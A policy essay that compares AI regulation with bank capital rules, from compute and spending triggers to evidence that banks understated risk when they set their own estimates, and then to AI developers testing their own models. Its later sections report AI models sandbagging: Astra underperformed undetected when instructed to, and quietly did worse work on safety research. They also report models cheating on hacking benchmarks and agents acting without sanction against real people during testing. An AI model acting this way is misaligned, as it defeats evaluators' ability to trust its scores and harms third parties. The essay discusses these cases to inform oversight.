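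The filter would work worst if progress stopped depending on large training runs. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, saw signs of this in January 2025, when developers were reportedly disappointed with their latest large runs and good training text was running short. He thought many more companies might then reach the frontier by different methods, leaving regulators unsure whom to watch. Leading models have since reached about a hundred times the European threshold, so the filter has lasted better than he feared, though it could still fail in the way he described.

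### Regulating the whole firm

Ball and Ramakrishnan draw a different conclusion from the flaws of compute. They would have the law cover companies instead of models. In their illustrative version, it applies to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They count between five and ten American firms at the frontier. The duties could then extend to everything a firm does, including small models, distilled models and internal use. They could also cover risks that don't come from any particular model, such as the theft of a secret training method or sabotage by an employee.

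Most of the routes in the table move activity outside a rule that covers models but keep it within the firm. Suppose a developer has a highly capable agent that has no information about pathogens, and a much weaker model that has a lot. Testing each one separately might reveal nothing alarming, but the agent could get the information from the weaker model. A regulator responsible for the whole firm can ask how the two could be used together.

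Firm-level rules also avoid having to define what counts as a new model, which is difficult when developers constantly adjust and recombine old ones. The firm would report regularly on dangerous abilities it had found in any of its systems, and separately on major decisions in between. Ball and Ramakrishnan oppose using dangerous abilities to decide whom the law covers, because developers would then have a reason not to look for them. This is a serious objection to using a weighted capability score to trigger regulation. It is weaker if the law covers the firm anyway and the score only affects how strict its duties are, though the firm would still have a reason not to look.

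Under consolidated supervision, bank supervisors also add up the assets of the companies a parent controls, so moving a loan from one subsidiary to another doesn't lower the group's capital requirement. American law generally treats a company as controlling a bank if it has at least 25% of any class of voting shares, though regulators can find control on other grounds. An exemption can easily undo the effect of consolidation, as happened with conduits. Accounting rules counted them as part of the group, but the capital rules exempted them. An AI law that covered the whole firm but exempted research prototypes could create the same gap.

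Model scores can't be added up across a firm the way loans can across a bank group. Ten nearly identical models aren't ten times as dangerous as one, and two complementary models may be more dangerous together than either score indicates. If a regulator wanted one score for a firm, it would make sense to test the most dangerous system that the firm's staff could assemble from everything it has. A $1 billion trigger is also another yes-or-no threshold, so it determines which firms to regulate but not how much to require of each.

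A firm that spends $1.5 billion could avoid such a trigger by dividing the spending equally among three companies, each well below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that other areas of law have dealt with such tricks, for example with banking law's control tests, and that with so few firms at the frontier, bad-faith attempts would be easy to spot. This is probably right for subsidiaries. A harder case is an independent start-up that trains a model on a large developer's chips and gives that developer an exclusive licence. A test based on shareholdings would not cover this arrangement, but one based on risk and reward, like the accounting board's, might.

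A more serious objection is that dangerous models may not come only from the companies that spend the most. Transformer argues that spending on a model is a worse guide to its performance than training compute, and that a company that distils someone else's model may need very little of either. Arnold and Bernardo prefer compute thresholds for now, partly because the special problems of advanced models come from the models and not from their developers, who vary considerably. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for dangerous models well behind the frontier. They suggest investing heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack, and argue that the largest firms would still need special rules because new risks are likely to appear at those firms first.

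A rule can use both triggers, so that the compute threshold covers large models from any developer and the spending threshold covers large developers regardless of what they train. Ball and Ramakrishnan call a mixed design a sensible intermediate step, and American states have moved in that direction. The laws in California and New York combine compute with revenue. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI, according to the think-tank report *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026). But revenue is a weaker test than spending. A new laboratory with $3 billion of investors' money to spend this year and nothing yet to sell would easily meet Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending trigger, but in California it would escape the duties reserved for large developers.

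## What happened when banks calculated their own risk

Coarse weights made much of the banks' arbitrage possible, and the obvious fix is to give each loan its own weight. Supervisors could hardly do this themselves, because a large bank has thousands of business borrowers and knows far more about them than any official does. Basel II therefore let banks estimate the risk of each loan, and a formula turned those estimates into weights, so banks gained from making low estimates.

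Weber (2010), in *New Governance, Financial Regulation, and Challenges to Legitimacy*, traces the decision to let banks calculate their own risk to the 1990s, when banking was becoming too complex for supervisors to follow and banks were building statistical models to manage their risks. Regulators hoped that using the same models would close the gap between what they knew and what the banks knew. Weber accepts that the gap was real, but argues that relying on the banks' models left regulators open to capture, in which an agency comes to serve the firms it oversees.

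### The internal ratings-based formula

The regulator kept control of the formula and the banks supplied the inputs, as the Basel Committee explained in *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005). IRB stands for "internal ratings-based". For a company loan, the formula uses these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| PD | Probability of default: the chance that the borrower fails to pay within a year |
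| LGD | Loss given default: the share of the loan that the bank then loses |
| EAD | Exposure at default: how much the borrower owes at that point |
| M | Effective maturity: the remaining life of the loan, in years |
| R | Correlation: how strongly borrowers' fortunes move together with the economy |

Under the "foundation" version of the approach, the bank estimates only the probability of default, and the regulator supplies standard values for most of the rest. Under the "advanced" version, the bank estimates the first four. The correlation always comes from the regulator. In the current rules, which are in the Basel Committee's *IRB approach* chapter, the capital needed per unit of exposure is

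K = LGD × [N((G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)) − PD] × (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) / (1 − 1.5 × b)

with

R = 0.12 × w + 0.24 × (1 − w), where w = (1 − e^(−50 × PD)) / (1 − e^(−50))

b = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)²

Risk-weighted assets are then K × 12.5 × EAD. The 12.5 is 1 divided by 8%, so 8% of the risk-weighted assets equals the capital. N is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a number into a probability, and G is its inverse.

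The formula assumes that each company's fortunes depend partly on the economy and partly on its own luck, and R is the economy's share of the variation. R runs from 24% for the safest companies down to 12% for the riskiest, which more often fail for reasons of their own. The term that begins with N is the share of similar borrowers that would default in a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse. Subtracting PD removes the defaults of an average year, which the bank should cover from its provisions and interest income. The last part adds capital for longer loans, since they have more time to go bad.

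A loan's weight doesn't depend on what else the bank holds, so a bank can simply add up the capital required for each loan. The Committee chose this design because it thought working out how each loan fits into a bank's portfolio would be too complex for most banks and supervisors. The drawback is that the formula requires no extra capital from a bank that lends to a single industry.

### One loan with two estimates

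Take a company loan with a loss given default of 45% and a maturity of 2.5 years. The bank can report a default probability of 1% or 0.5%:

| Step | PD of 1% | PD of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 19.3% | 21.3% |
| Defaults in the one-in-a-thousand year | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| After subtracting an average year's defaults | 13.0% | 9.3% |
| After multiplying by the loss given default | 5.9% | 4.2% |
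| Maturity factor | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| Capital per 100 lent | 7.4 | 5.6 |
| Risk weight | 92% | 70% |

The lower estimate reduces the capital the bank must hold for the same borrower by 1.8 per 100 lent, a quarter of the requirement. On 200 such loans, the two estimates differ by one default a year.

Small changes in the estimated default probability matter most for the safest borrowers. The Basel Committee's *Application guidance* lists risk weights for a loss given default of 40%. Lowering the default probability from 0.5% to 0.4% cuts the weight from 61.9% to 55.8%. For riskier borrowers, it takes a reduction five times as large, from 2.5% to 2%, to cut the weight by about as much. The capital requirement is proportional to the loss given default, so lowering that estimate from 45% to 30% cuts the requirement by a third, whatever the default probability.

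### The German evidence

Germany introduced the approach in 2007 in a way that resembled an experiment. Of the 1,603 banks in the data, 45 applied to use their own estimates, and most of these were large. Supervisors approved their models one loan portfolio at a time over several years, so the same bank had some loans under the new formula and others still under the fixed weights. It had to report default probabilities for both groups, but only those for the first group affected its capital requirement.

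Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, compared these estimates with what happened. They used the central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million, from 2008 to 2012:

| Loans at the 45 banks | Average reported default probability | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates set the capital requirement | 1.76% | 2.59% |
| Estimates had no effect on capital yet | 2.62% | 2.17% |

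The banks' risk estimates were too low by 0.8 percentage points where they affected the banks' capital, and somewhat too high where they didn't. An earlier version of the study, *The limits of model-based regulation* in the European Central Bank's working-paper series, put the underestimate at 0.5 to 1 percentage points.

Because the two groups of loans might have differed in other ways, Behn and colleagues looked at companies that borrowed from two of these banks in the same year, with one loan under each set of rules. Both banks were estimating the chance that the same company would default within a year. The estimates that counted towards capital were 22% to 29% lower. For a typical borrower, correcting them would raise the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%.

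The bias was largest where it saved the most capital. Behn and colleagues sorted the loans under the new formula into four equal groups by reported default probability, and recalculated the capital needed on the part of each loan without collateral:

| Reported default probability | Actual defaults as a multiple of those reported | Capital per 100, as reported | Capital per 100, at actual default rates |
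|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 | 1.9 | 6.1 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | 6.7 | 9.4 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | 13.5 | 14.3 |

By this rough calculation, the banks needed another €34.7 billion of capital, 76% more than they were required to have for these loans. The table probably exaggerates the pattern, because any group of loans chosen for its low estimates will include many that the bank underestimated by honest mistake. Honest mistakes should also have made the estimates in the highest group too high on average, but those were too low as well.

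The banks seem to have known that the loans under the new formula were riskier. They charged an average of 8.8% interest on these loans and 7.9% on the others, and the difference remained when Behn and colleagues compared loans to the same company in the same year. Behn and colleagues reconstructed these rates from companies' accounts, for a small part of the sample. The banks did not keep all the extra interest as a cushion against losses. Those that used their own models paid out 40% of their profits to shareholders, while the other banks as a group kept all of theirs and raised new capital.

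### How the bias arose without fraud

Behn and colleagues found the problem mainly in new lending, and they don't accuse the banks of fraud. When a portfolio moved to the new formula, the default estimates for its existing loans did not drop. Supervisors would have noticed if they had. But among loans under the new formula, banks underestimated defaults by more on those made in the year after the reform than on those made in the year before. The difference was 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and about 1 point in 2010. Loans under the fixed weights showed no such change.

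One likely cause is that staff had less reason to put hard-to-check information into the model, such as a loan officer's doubts about a company's managers. Recording those doubts now increased the capital the bank had to hold. The approved model could therefore become less accurate without being changed. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

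A more innocent explanation for the low risk estimates is the winner's curse. Suppose five banks assess a company honestly and make different errors. The most optimistic bank offers the best terms and gets the business, so the estimates that reach the supervisor are too low on average. Behn and colleagues can't rule out that this played a part. But a bank that thought a borrower was safer should have charged it less, and these banks charged more.

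Loan losses were higher and risk weights were lower under the advanced version, where banks had more to estimate, than under the foundation version. This is some evidence against another possible explanation, that supervisors had made the models too rigid by discouraging staff from overriding them, because more freedom should then have helped. The samples were too small for a firm statistical conclusion.

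The reform was meant to make banking safer, but it also gave an advantage to large banks, whose failure would do the most damage. Banks that adopted their own risk models increased lending by about 9% relative to those that didn't, and only large banks could afford the systems this required.

### Banks that rated the same borrower

In the United States, groups of banks often share a large loan. In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) used supervisors' records of such loans to 7,569 borrowers between 2010 and 2013, which included default probabilities reported by fifteen banks. For each loan, they took the median estimate as a benchmark and measured how far each bank's estimate was from it.

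Banks with less capital reported lower risk. A bank whose ratio of core capital to risk-weighted assets was one percentage point lower reported default probabilities 0.07 points lower on average. Across whole portfolios, the gap in reported default probabilities between weak and strong banks reached one percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted assets for a typical loan by 33%.

Plosser and Santos followed banks over time and found that a bank's risk estimates fell relative to its peers' when its own capital ratio fell. This is evidence against the explanation that weak banks are simply run by optimists, who choose thin capital and also expect few defaults. Weak banks' estimates also explained less of the interest they charged, which suggests that the banks left out information they used to set interest rates. The bias was smaller for companies listed on the stock market, about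 which more is public.

The one-point gap and the 33% come from a 2014 working paper that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York labelled preliminary. The journal version, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018), reports an effect in the same direction, stronger for large, risky and opaque loans, but its abstract doesn't give the size. Some of the banks were still in a trial period in which their estimates did not yet determine their capital. Comparing banks also shows only which banks' estimates were lower, whereas the German study could check the estimates against defaults.

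Behn and colleagues found that the bias was worst among the safest borrowers, while Plosser and Santos found that it was worst among the riskiest. These findings are compatible because the first is mainly about proportions and the second is about percentage points. Cutting an estimate from 0.2% to 0.1% halves it but removes only 0.1 points, while cutting one from 4% to 3.6% removes 0.4 points. Both studies attributed their results to the shape of the formula, but an explanation that fits both patterns is weaker evidence of motive than either paper implies. Both also found a link between the bias and thin capital, which is more convincing evidence.

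Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, found large disagreements between banks but less evidence of a motive. They examined 659 shared loans, using estimates that nine large American banks gave the Federal Reserve in May 2011. Half the pairs of default estimates for the same loan were within 0.17 percentage points of each other, but the median estimate was only 0.36%, and more than a tenth of the pairs differed by over a full point. For 93 of the loans, the banks disagreed about whether the loan had collateral.

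Few of the nine banks gave consistently high or low estimates of default probability. They differed more systematically on loss given default, where one bank's estimates were 12.8 percentage points below the median bank's and another's were 17.4 points above. If a typical estimate is 41%, the first bank would estimate about 28% and the second about 58%, so the second would need about twice as much capital for the same loans.

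Supervisors also ran tests in which several banks assessed the same hypothetical portfolio. Britain's Financial Services Authority ran one in 2011 and found that banks differed in their estimates of both default probability and loss given default. In 2013 the Basel Committee published the results of a test in which 32 large international banks estimated the risk of the same governments, banks and companies. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but not on how risky they were. If all the banks had started with a capital ratio of 10%, the differences in their estimates could have moved some of them by as much as two percentage points in either direction, though most would have stayed closer to 10%.

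### The case for internal models

Some of this disagreement reflects real differences between banks. A bank with experienced lawyers may recover more from a failed borrower, so two banks can both be right to expect different losses on the same loan. Firestone and Rezende found some support for this, since banks that expected larger losses tended to hold smaller shares of the loan. A bank that was only adjusting its figures for the regulator would have no reason to do that. This reasoning doesn't apply to default probability, because a company that defaults on one bank generally defaults on all of them.

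In the Basel Committee's 2013 study, up to three-quarters of the variation in average risk weights between banks came from differences in the assets they held. A risk-based rule should produce that kind of variation.

The models also contain real information. In Germany, approved models distinguished future defaulters from other borrowers better than models still awaiting approval did, even though the approved models' estimates were too low overall. In the Basel Committee's table, a company with a default probability of 0.05% has a risk weight of 17%, and one with a probability of 20% has a weight of 212%. A flat weight of 100% is almost six times too high for the first company and less than half of what it should be for the second. A bias of 12.5% to 17.5% in the capital requirement looks modest next to errors of that size.

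That comparison is fair for judging which borrowers a bank will favour. But banks also need enough capital in total, and this is where the bias did the damage. If every bank had understated risk by the same proportion, regulators could have scaled up all the requirements to compensate. That would have been unfair, because the weakest banks understated risk most and the best-capitalised German banks hardly at all. Behn and colleagues do not claim that the reform was harmful on balance, since cheaper credit for sound companies may have had some value.

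Having supervisors build the models might not have helped either. Banks would still choose which loans to make and which facts to record, and Behn and colleagues expect that banks would learn where an official model underestimated risk.

### What the supervisors checked

Before a German bank could use a model for its capital requirement, it had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years and had enough data on past loans. It then had to validate the model every year and correct it if defaults didn't match its predictions. If loan officers overrode the results too often, the supervisor could demand a revision. The bank also had to follow an agreed timetable for moving its portfolios to the model-based approach, and couldn't pick individual loans to move. These checks were serious, but the supervisor approved a model based on how it had performed before its results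 affected capital.

Backtesting, which compares a model's predictions with later outcomes, should catch what approval misses. It works fairly well for market risk, where banks have had to do it since the 1990s. The model estimates a daily loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of trading days, or two or three times a year. If the bank exceeds it five or more times in a year, its capital requirement normally rises. A supervisor gets about 250 results a year from one model, and the penalty is fixed in advance.

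Supervisors can check a credit model against only one default rate a year. Suppose a bank's model predicts that 1% of its 500 borrowers will default, or five borrowers, when the true rate is 1.5%. Even if the model were accurate, the bank would see nine or more defaults in about one year in fifteen. A supervisor who wants to wrongly challenge at most one accurate model in twenty therefore has to set the threshold at ten defaults. At the true rate of 1.5%, the bank will reach that threshold in only about 22% of years. With 50,000 borrowers, the same error would mean 250 more defaults than predicted, which would be easy to detect. Real defaults also cluster in recessions, so a bank can blame a bad year on the economy.

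Plosser and Santos add that banks faced no specified penalty if their credit models performed poorly. They cite a result from the economics of law enforcement that people report honestly only if the expected punishment for hiding something is greater than what they would lose by admitting it. A bank that admits to more risk must hold more capital.

Comparing banks' risk estimates with each other, as the Federal Reserve's survey and the hypothetical portfolios do, is quicker than waiting for defaults. But a bank that knows about the comparison may report what it expects the others to report, and if they all understate risk, the median is too low as well. Agreement between banks is therefore weak evidence of accuracy. Böhnke, Ongena and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Roots of Internal Credit Risk Models*, followed 52 European banks that adopted internal models. The banks' average ratio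 of risk-weighted assets to total assets fell from 49.8% in 2007 to 35.5% in 2019, and the differences between banks narrowed, even though finer measurement should have made banks with different risks look more different.

Böhnke and colleagues also provide some evidence that strict supervision helps. In countries with lax rules, the ratio fell sharply when banks switched to their own models, and then kept falling. Where supervision was strict, it fell less at first and later held steady or rose. The countries also differ in their economies and banking histories, so supervision may not explain all of the difference.

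The most intensive check was the European Central Bank's targeted review of internal models. Behn and colleagues describe more than 200 on-site examinations, involving about 100 staff. The ECB reported in 2021 that the review had raised the risk-weighted assets covered by the examined models by about €275 billion, or 12%. It also concluded that banks could keep using internal models. The review shows that determined inspectors can recover a good part of the missing capital, but it finished 14 years after Basel II came into use. By then the Basel Committee had also agreed on an output floor to limit how much internal models could lower capital requirements, and American regulators later planned to drop internal models for credit risk.

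### Why researchers could detect the bias

The German study had 237,985 yearly observations of loans under the new formula. The banks' estimates implied about 4,200 defaults among them, but about 6,200 occurred. Chance can't explain a gap that large. Supervisors used the same banks' records, but they assessed hundreds of models one at a time, and each model had far fewer defaults. They also couldn't see the interest rates on individual loans.

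Default is also a fairly clear event that either happens within a year or doesn't. The register recorded it for every large loan, whether or not the bank wanted to report it. Because several banks had rated the same company, researchers could separate a bank's optimism from the company's real condition. Some estimates had no effect on capital, so researchers could also see what the same banks reported when they had nothing to gain. Even with these advantages, the first version of the study did not appear until 2014, seven years after the reform.

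Parts of banking lack these conditions. A bank that lends to 200 very safe borrowers and gives each a default probability of 0.05% should expect, on average, one default every ten years. If the true probability is twice as high, it should expect one every five years. No supervisor can tell the two apart within a useful time. In 2014 Jens Weidmann, then head of Germany's central bank, cited such portfolios as an example of the flaws in the risk-based approach. The current rules, as published by the Bank for International Settlements, do not let a bank report a default probability below 0.05% for a company. They also no longer allow the advanced version of the approach for some borrowers, chiefly other banks and very large companies.

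## AI developers as judges of their own models

AI developers also run most of the tests that determine their duties. They have more freedom than the banks, which only supplied estimates for the regulator's formula. A developer usually chooses the tests, sets the score that counts as dangerous, and interprets the results.

The developer also decides how much effort to put into elicitation, which means trying to bring out a model's best performance in testing, for example by giving it better tools, clearer instructions or more time. Weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe, so a developer that wanted a low score could get one without falsifying anything.

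### How OpenAI assessed GPT-6 Astra

A system card is the safety document a developer publishes with a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) explains how the company assessed the model against the High and Critical thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement.

To test for the High level in biology, OpenAI gave the model four tests of practical laboratory knowledge. On three of them, the score to beat was roughly that of an expert at the 80th percentile. On the fourth, a test of tacit knowledge, it was the score for choosing the experts' most common answer to each question.

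| Test | Questions | Mark to beat | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published lab protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished lab protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous questions, and a refusal can hide knowledge. On the tacit-knowledge test, Astra got 38 questions right and refused to fully answer about 16. OpenAI counts these refusals as successes to get a cautious upper estimate of 90%. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested the model, excludes refused questions, which would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. Counting refusals as failures gives 63%, in which case Astra passes only two of the four tests.

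OpenAI has no formula for combining the four results. It noted that three were above their marks, that two of those three tests may be saturated, and that laboratory studies with human volunteers could still change the conclusion. As a precaution, it then treated the model as High.

For the Critical level in biology, OpenAI used four tests in which the model had to predict the results of laboratory experiments. OpenAI wrote that the pass marks for three of the tests were difficult to set, and it based them largely on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra missed all four marks. It came closest on a test about engineered virus shells, where it scored 0.53 against a mark of 0.60. If the mark had been 0.50, both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, would have passed that test.

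In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws and build working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a widely used web browser and the core of an operating system, with up to 64 helper agents. The experts supervised but weren't allowed to offer ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack. It broke into the operating system within 12 hours.

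Irregular, a security firm that tested Astra for OpenAI, had less clear-cut results. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the top "Elite" class. The difficulty labels are also uncertain, because Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a higher success rate on Hard challenges (39%) than on Medium ones (30%).

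OpenAI had to decide whether a browser, an operating system and a few dozen less protected products amount to "many hardened" systems. In August it said it could not rule out the Critical level, and by 1 September it had concluded, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that the model met the threshold. This looks like a cautious reading of the evidence, but a company that read "many" more strictly could have kept the same model at High without breaking its own rules.

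Anthropic also relied on judgement when it assessed its Mythos 5.1 model. It concluded that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It held this view "with some uncertainty".

### Choices that move a result

Testers make many smaller choices before anyone interprets a score, and some of these have large measured effects:

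| Choice | Model and test | One result | Another result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software around the model | GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | 17.5% (low) | 62.7% (maximum) |
| Model version | Mythos Preview on a simulated network attack | 3 of 10 runs | 6 of 10 runs |
| Reported statistic | GPT-6 Astra on Irregular's long attack tasks | 59% average success | 90% solved at least once |
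| Treatment of cheating | 22 models on hacking tasks | 26.1% solved honestly | 41.5% passed |

ARC-AGI-3 tests a model on unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. With the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. The older GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the other. At low reasoning effort, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%.

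The harness can also change which model comes first. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported standard-harness scores of 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra. In ARC Prize's results table, GPT-6.2 Astra leads by 100% to 97.7%.

ARC Prize has good reasons to report scores from both setups, since the standard one puts every developer's model on equal terms and the other is closer to how customers use the model. A regulator measuring danger should prefer whichever setup gets more out of the model, because a capable attacker would use it too. But people keep improving the software used in these setups after a model's release, so an earlier score can become too low even if nobody retrains the model.

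More attempts have a similar effect. If a model succeeds at an attack 30% of the time and the attempts are independent, it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. That figure is relevant when attackers can retry unnoticed, but the average is more informative when a failed attempt would alert the defenders. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, has also found that letting agents use more computation during a test changes their measured ability and even how fast the best models appear to be improving.

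Small samples make comparisons between versions hard to interpret. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network twice as often as the earlier one. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. The newer version also solved a second simulation that no earlier model had, which is better evidence of improvement. A model's score also depends on the statistic chosen. AISI found the earlier version finished 30% of its runs but completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%.

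Test makers also revise their tests. OpenAI used a slightly different scoring method for the hacking test ExploitBench than in its previous system card, which raised scores a little. It also replaced the public grading software for another hacking test after finding that the software couldn't reliably detect whether a model had exploited the intended flaw. Both changes may be improvements, but they make scores from different years harder to compare.

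Poor elicitation makes scores too low, but cheating has the opposite effect. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and checked all 1,518 records. Under ordinary instructions, 37.1% of passes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution or reading the answer from the test's own files. Explicit rules and a threat of automatic failure reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more under stricter instructions. An earlier audit by the American standards agency NIST found cheating in only 0.3% of the logs from one hacking benchmark. A regulator would therefore need records of what a model did as well as its score.

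### Selective reporting and contaminated tests

Developers also choose which results to publish. The best-known evidence concerns Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that a few large companies could test many private variants and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4.

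Even if all 27 variants were equally good, the luckiest would score, on average, about two standard errors above its true level. With a standard error of 5 rating points, that is a gain of 10 points with no improvement in the model. The leaderboard's operators disputed several of the study's figures. They said that private testing was open to all developers and helped them find the model people preferred, and that any lucky advantage was small and faded as new votes came in. This is a fair defence of a leaderboard that keeps collecting votes, but it would not apply to a one-off safety test, where a lucky or unlucky result stays in the record.

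A benchmark is contaminated if its questions or answers were in the model's training data. SWE-bench Verified, one of the six benchmarks in the Joint Research Centre's suggested basket, had this problem. In February 2026 OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI. Models had seen some of the problems in training, which raised their scores. But many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which lowered scores, and nobody could tell from a score which error was larger.

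OpenAI suspects that contamination also inflated Astra's 100% on ExploitBench. In one task, the model failed to build an attack from the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI made a new version of the test from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff, and Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI reported its doubts in the system card but put the 100% in the opening paragraph of its launch announcement, next to the 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. Readers could at least find the lower ARC-AGI-3 score, because ARC Prize had published both scores the same day, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out.

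Keeping test questions secret reduces contamination. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the organisers report top scores only on question sets that are not public. But secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find faulty questions, like those in SWE-bench Verified.

In all these cases, developers gained from higher scores, because capability attracts customers and investors. If obligations rose with a dangerous-capability score, a developer would have a reason to use the same methods to lower its score, for instance by testing 27 variants and reporting the lowest result. No published study appears to show developers biasing dangerous-capability results to avoid obligations. The bank studies don't provide this evidence either, since they cover only how banks behaved under a particular capital rule.

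OpenAI's treatment of Astra is some evidence against such bias, because the company counted refusals as successes and gave its own model the highest cyber rating. But this is only one case, and the rating did not stop the release. Developers have also had little need to bias their results so far, since they set most of the thresholds themselves. Researchers cannot compare two sets of estimates from AI developers, as they could with the German banks.

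### What outside testers add

AISI's latest cyber test provides a second assessment to compare with the Astra rating. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. It took five months to build, with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

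Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78% under those conditions. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. The agreement is valuable because AISI designed its own test and sells no models. But the conditions favoured the models. The network had no active defenders, a setup error gave the models extra starting access, and AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. AISI stresses that the results therefore don't describe the models as the public uses them.

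Turning off the safeguards was the right way to measure capability, but a regulator deciding on duties would also want to know how well the safeguards work. The test is also of limited use for scoring because both models solved it every time and differed only in cost and time, with medians of $168 and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, and $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

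Private firms can cover more models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports. The firm keeps its test questions private and says it publishes every result, which would rule out the selection that Singh and colleagues found. Most of its headline tests measure whether safeguards hold and how agents behave, so they don't replace tests of dangerous capability, but they could help a regulator decide how closely to check other results. In Gray Swan's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A regulator should therefore look carefully at how Gemini 3.8 Flash got any high score.

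Outside testers can buy an ordinary subscription, but they need the developer's help to test a model before release or without its safeguards. AISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic is voluntary, and OpenAI published the summaries of SecureBio's and Irregular's tests. Testing can also be dangerous. AISI disclosed that during a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Each additional tester adds another place where this could happen, so regulators would have to require secure testing facilities as well as independence.

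### Which bank checks could carry over

An AI model may recognise a test and behave differently, whereas a borrower's chance of default doesn't change because a bank is estimating it for the regulator. OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to underperform in evaluations, could do so without its monitors noticing. In November 2026 OpenAI also reported that the model had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. A low score can therefore mean that the model lacks the ability, that the testers didn't try hard enough, or that the model held back. Better tools and more attempts help when testers haven't tried hard enough, but a model that deliberately holds back could do so on every attempt.

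Backtesting is less useful for AI than for banking because catastrophes are so rare. Even a long period without an attack wouldn't show that a developer had overestimated its model's risk, because the safeguards might have prevented one.

A regulator can backtest claims about capability. If a developer concludes that its model can't break into a certain class of system and an outside team gets it to do so three months later, the developer's assessment was wrong, and the regulator can learn this without waiting for an attack. Such errors may be common enough for a count to be useful. As with banks' market-risk models, the regulator could announce the consequences in advance, such as stricter testing for any developer with more than two such errors in a year. It would have to take into account any better software that appeared after the original test.

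The most promising check to borrow from banking is to have several testers assess the same model, much as researchers compared banks that had lent to the same company. AISI and its American counterpart have already tested models together, including the Chinese model Kimi K3 in 2026. A joint test combines the teams' skills but produces only one result. To reveal bias or weak elicitation, the teams would have to work separately and submit their results before seeing each other's.

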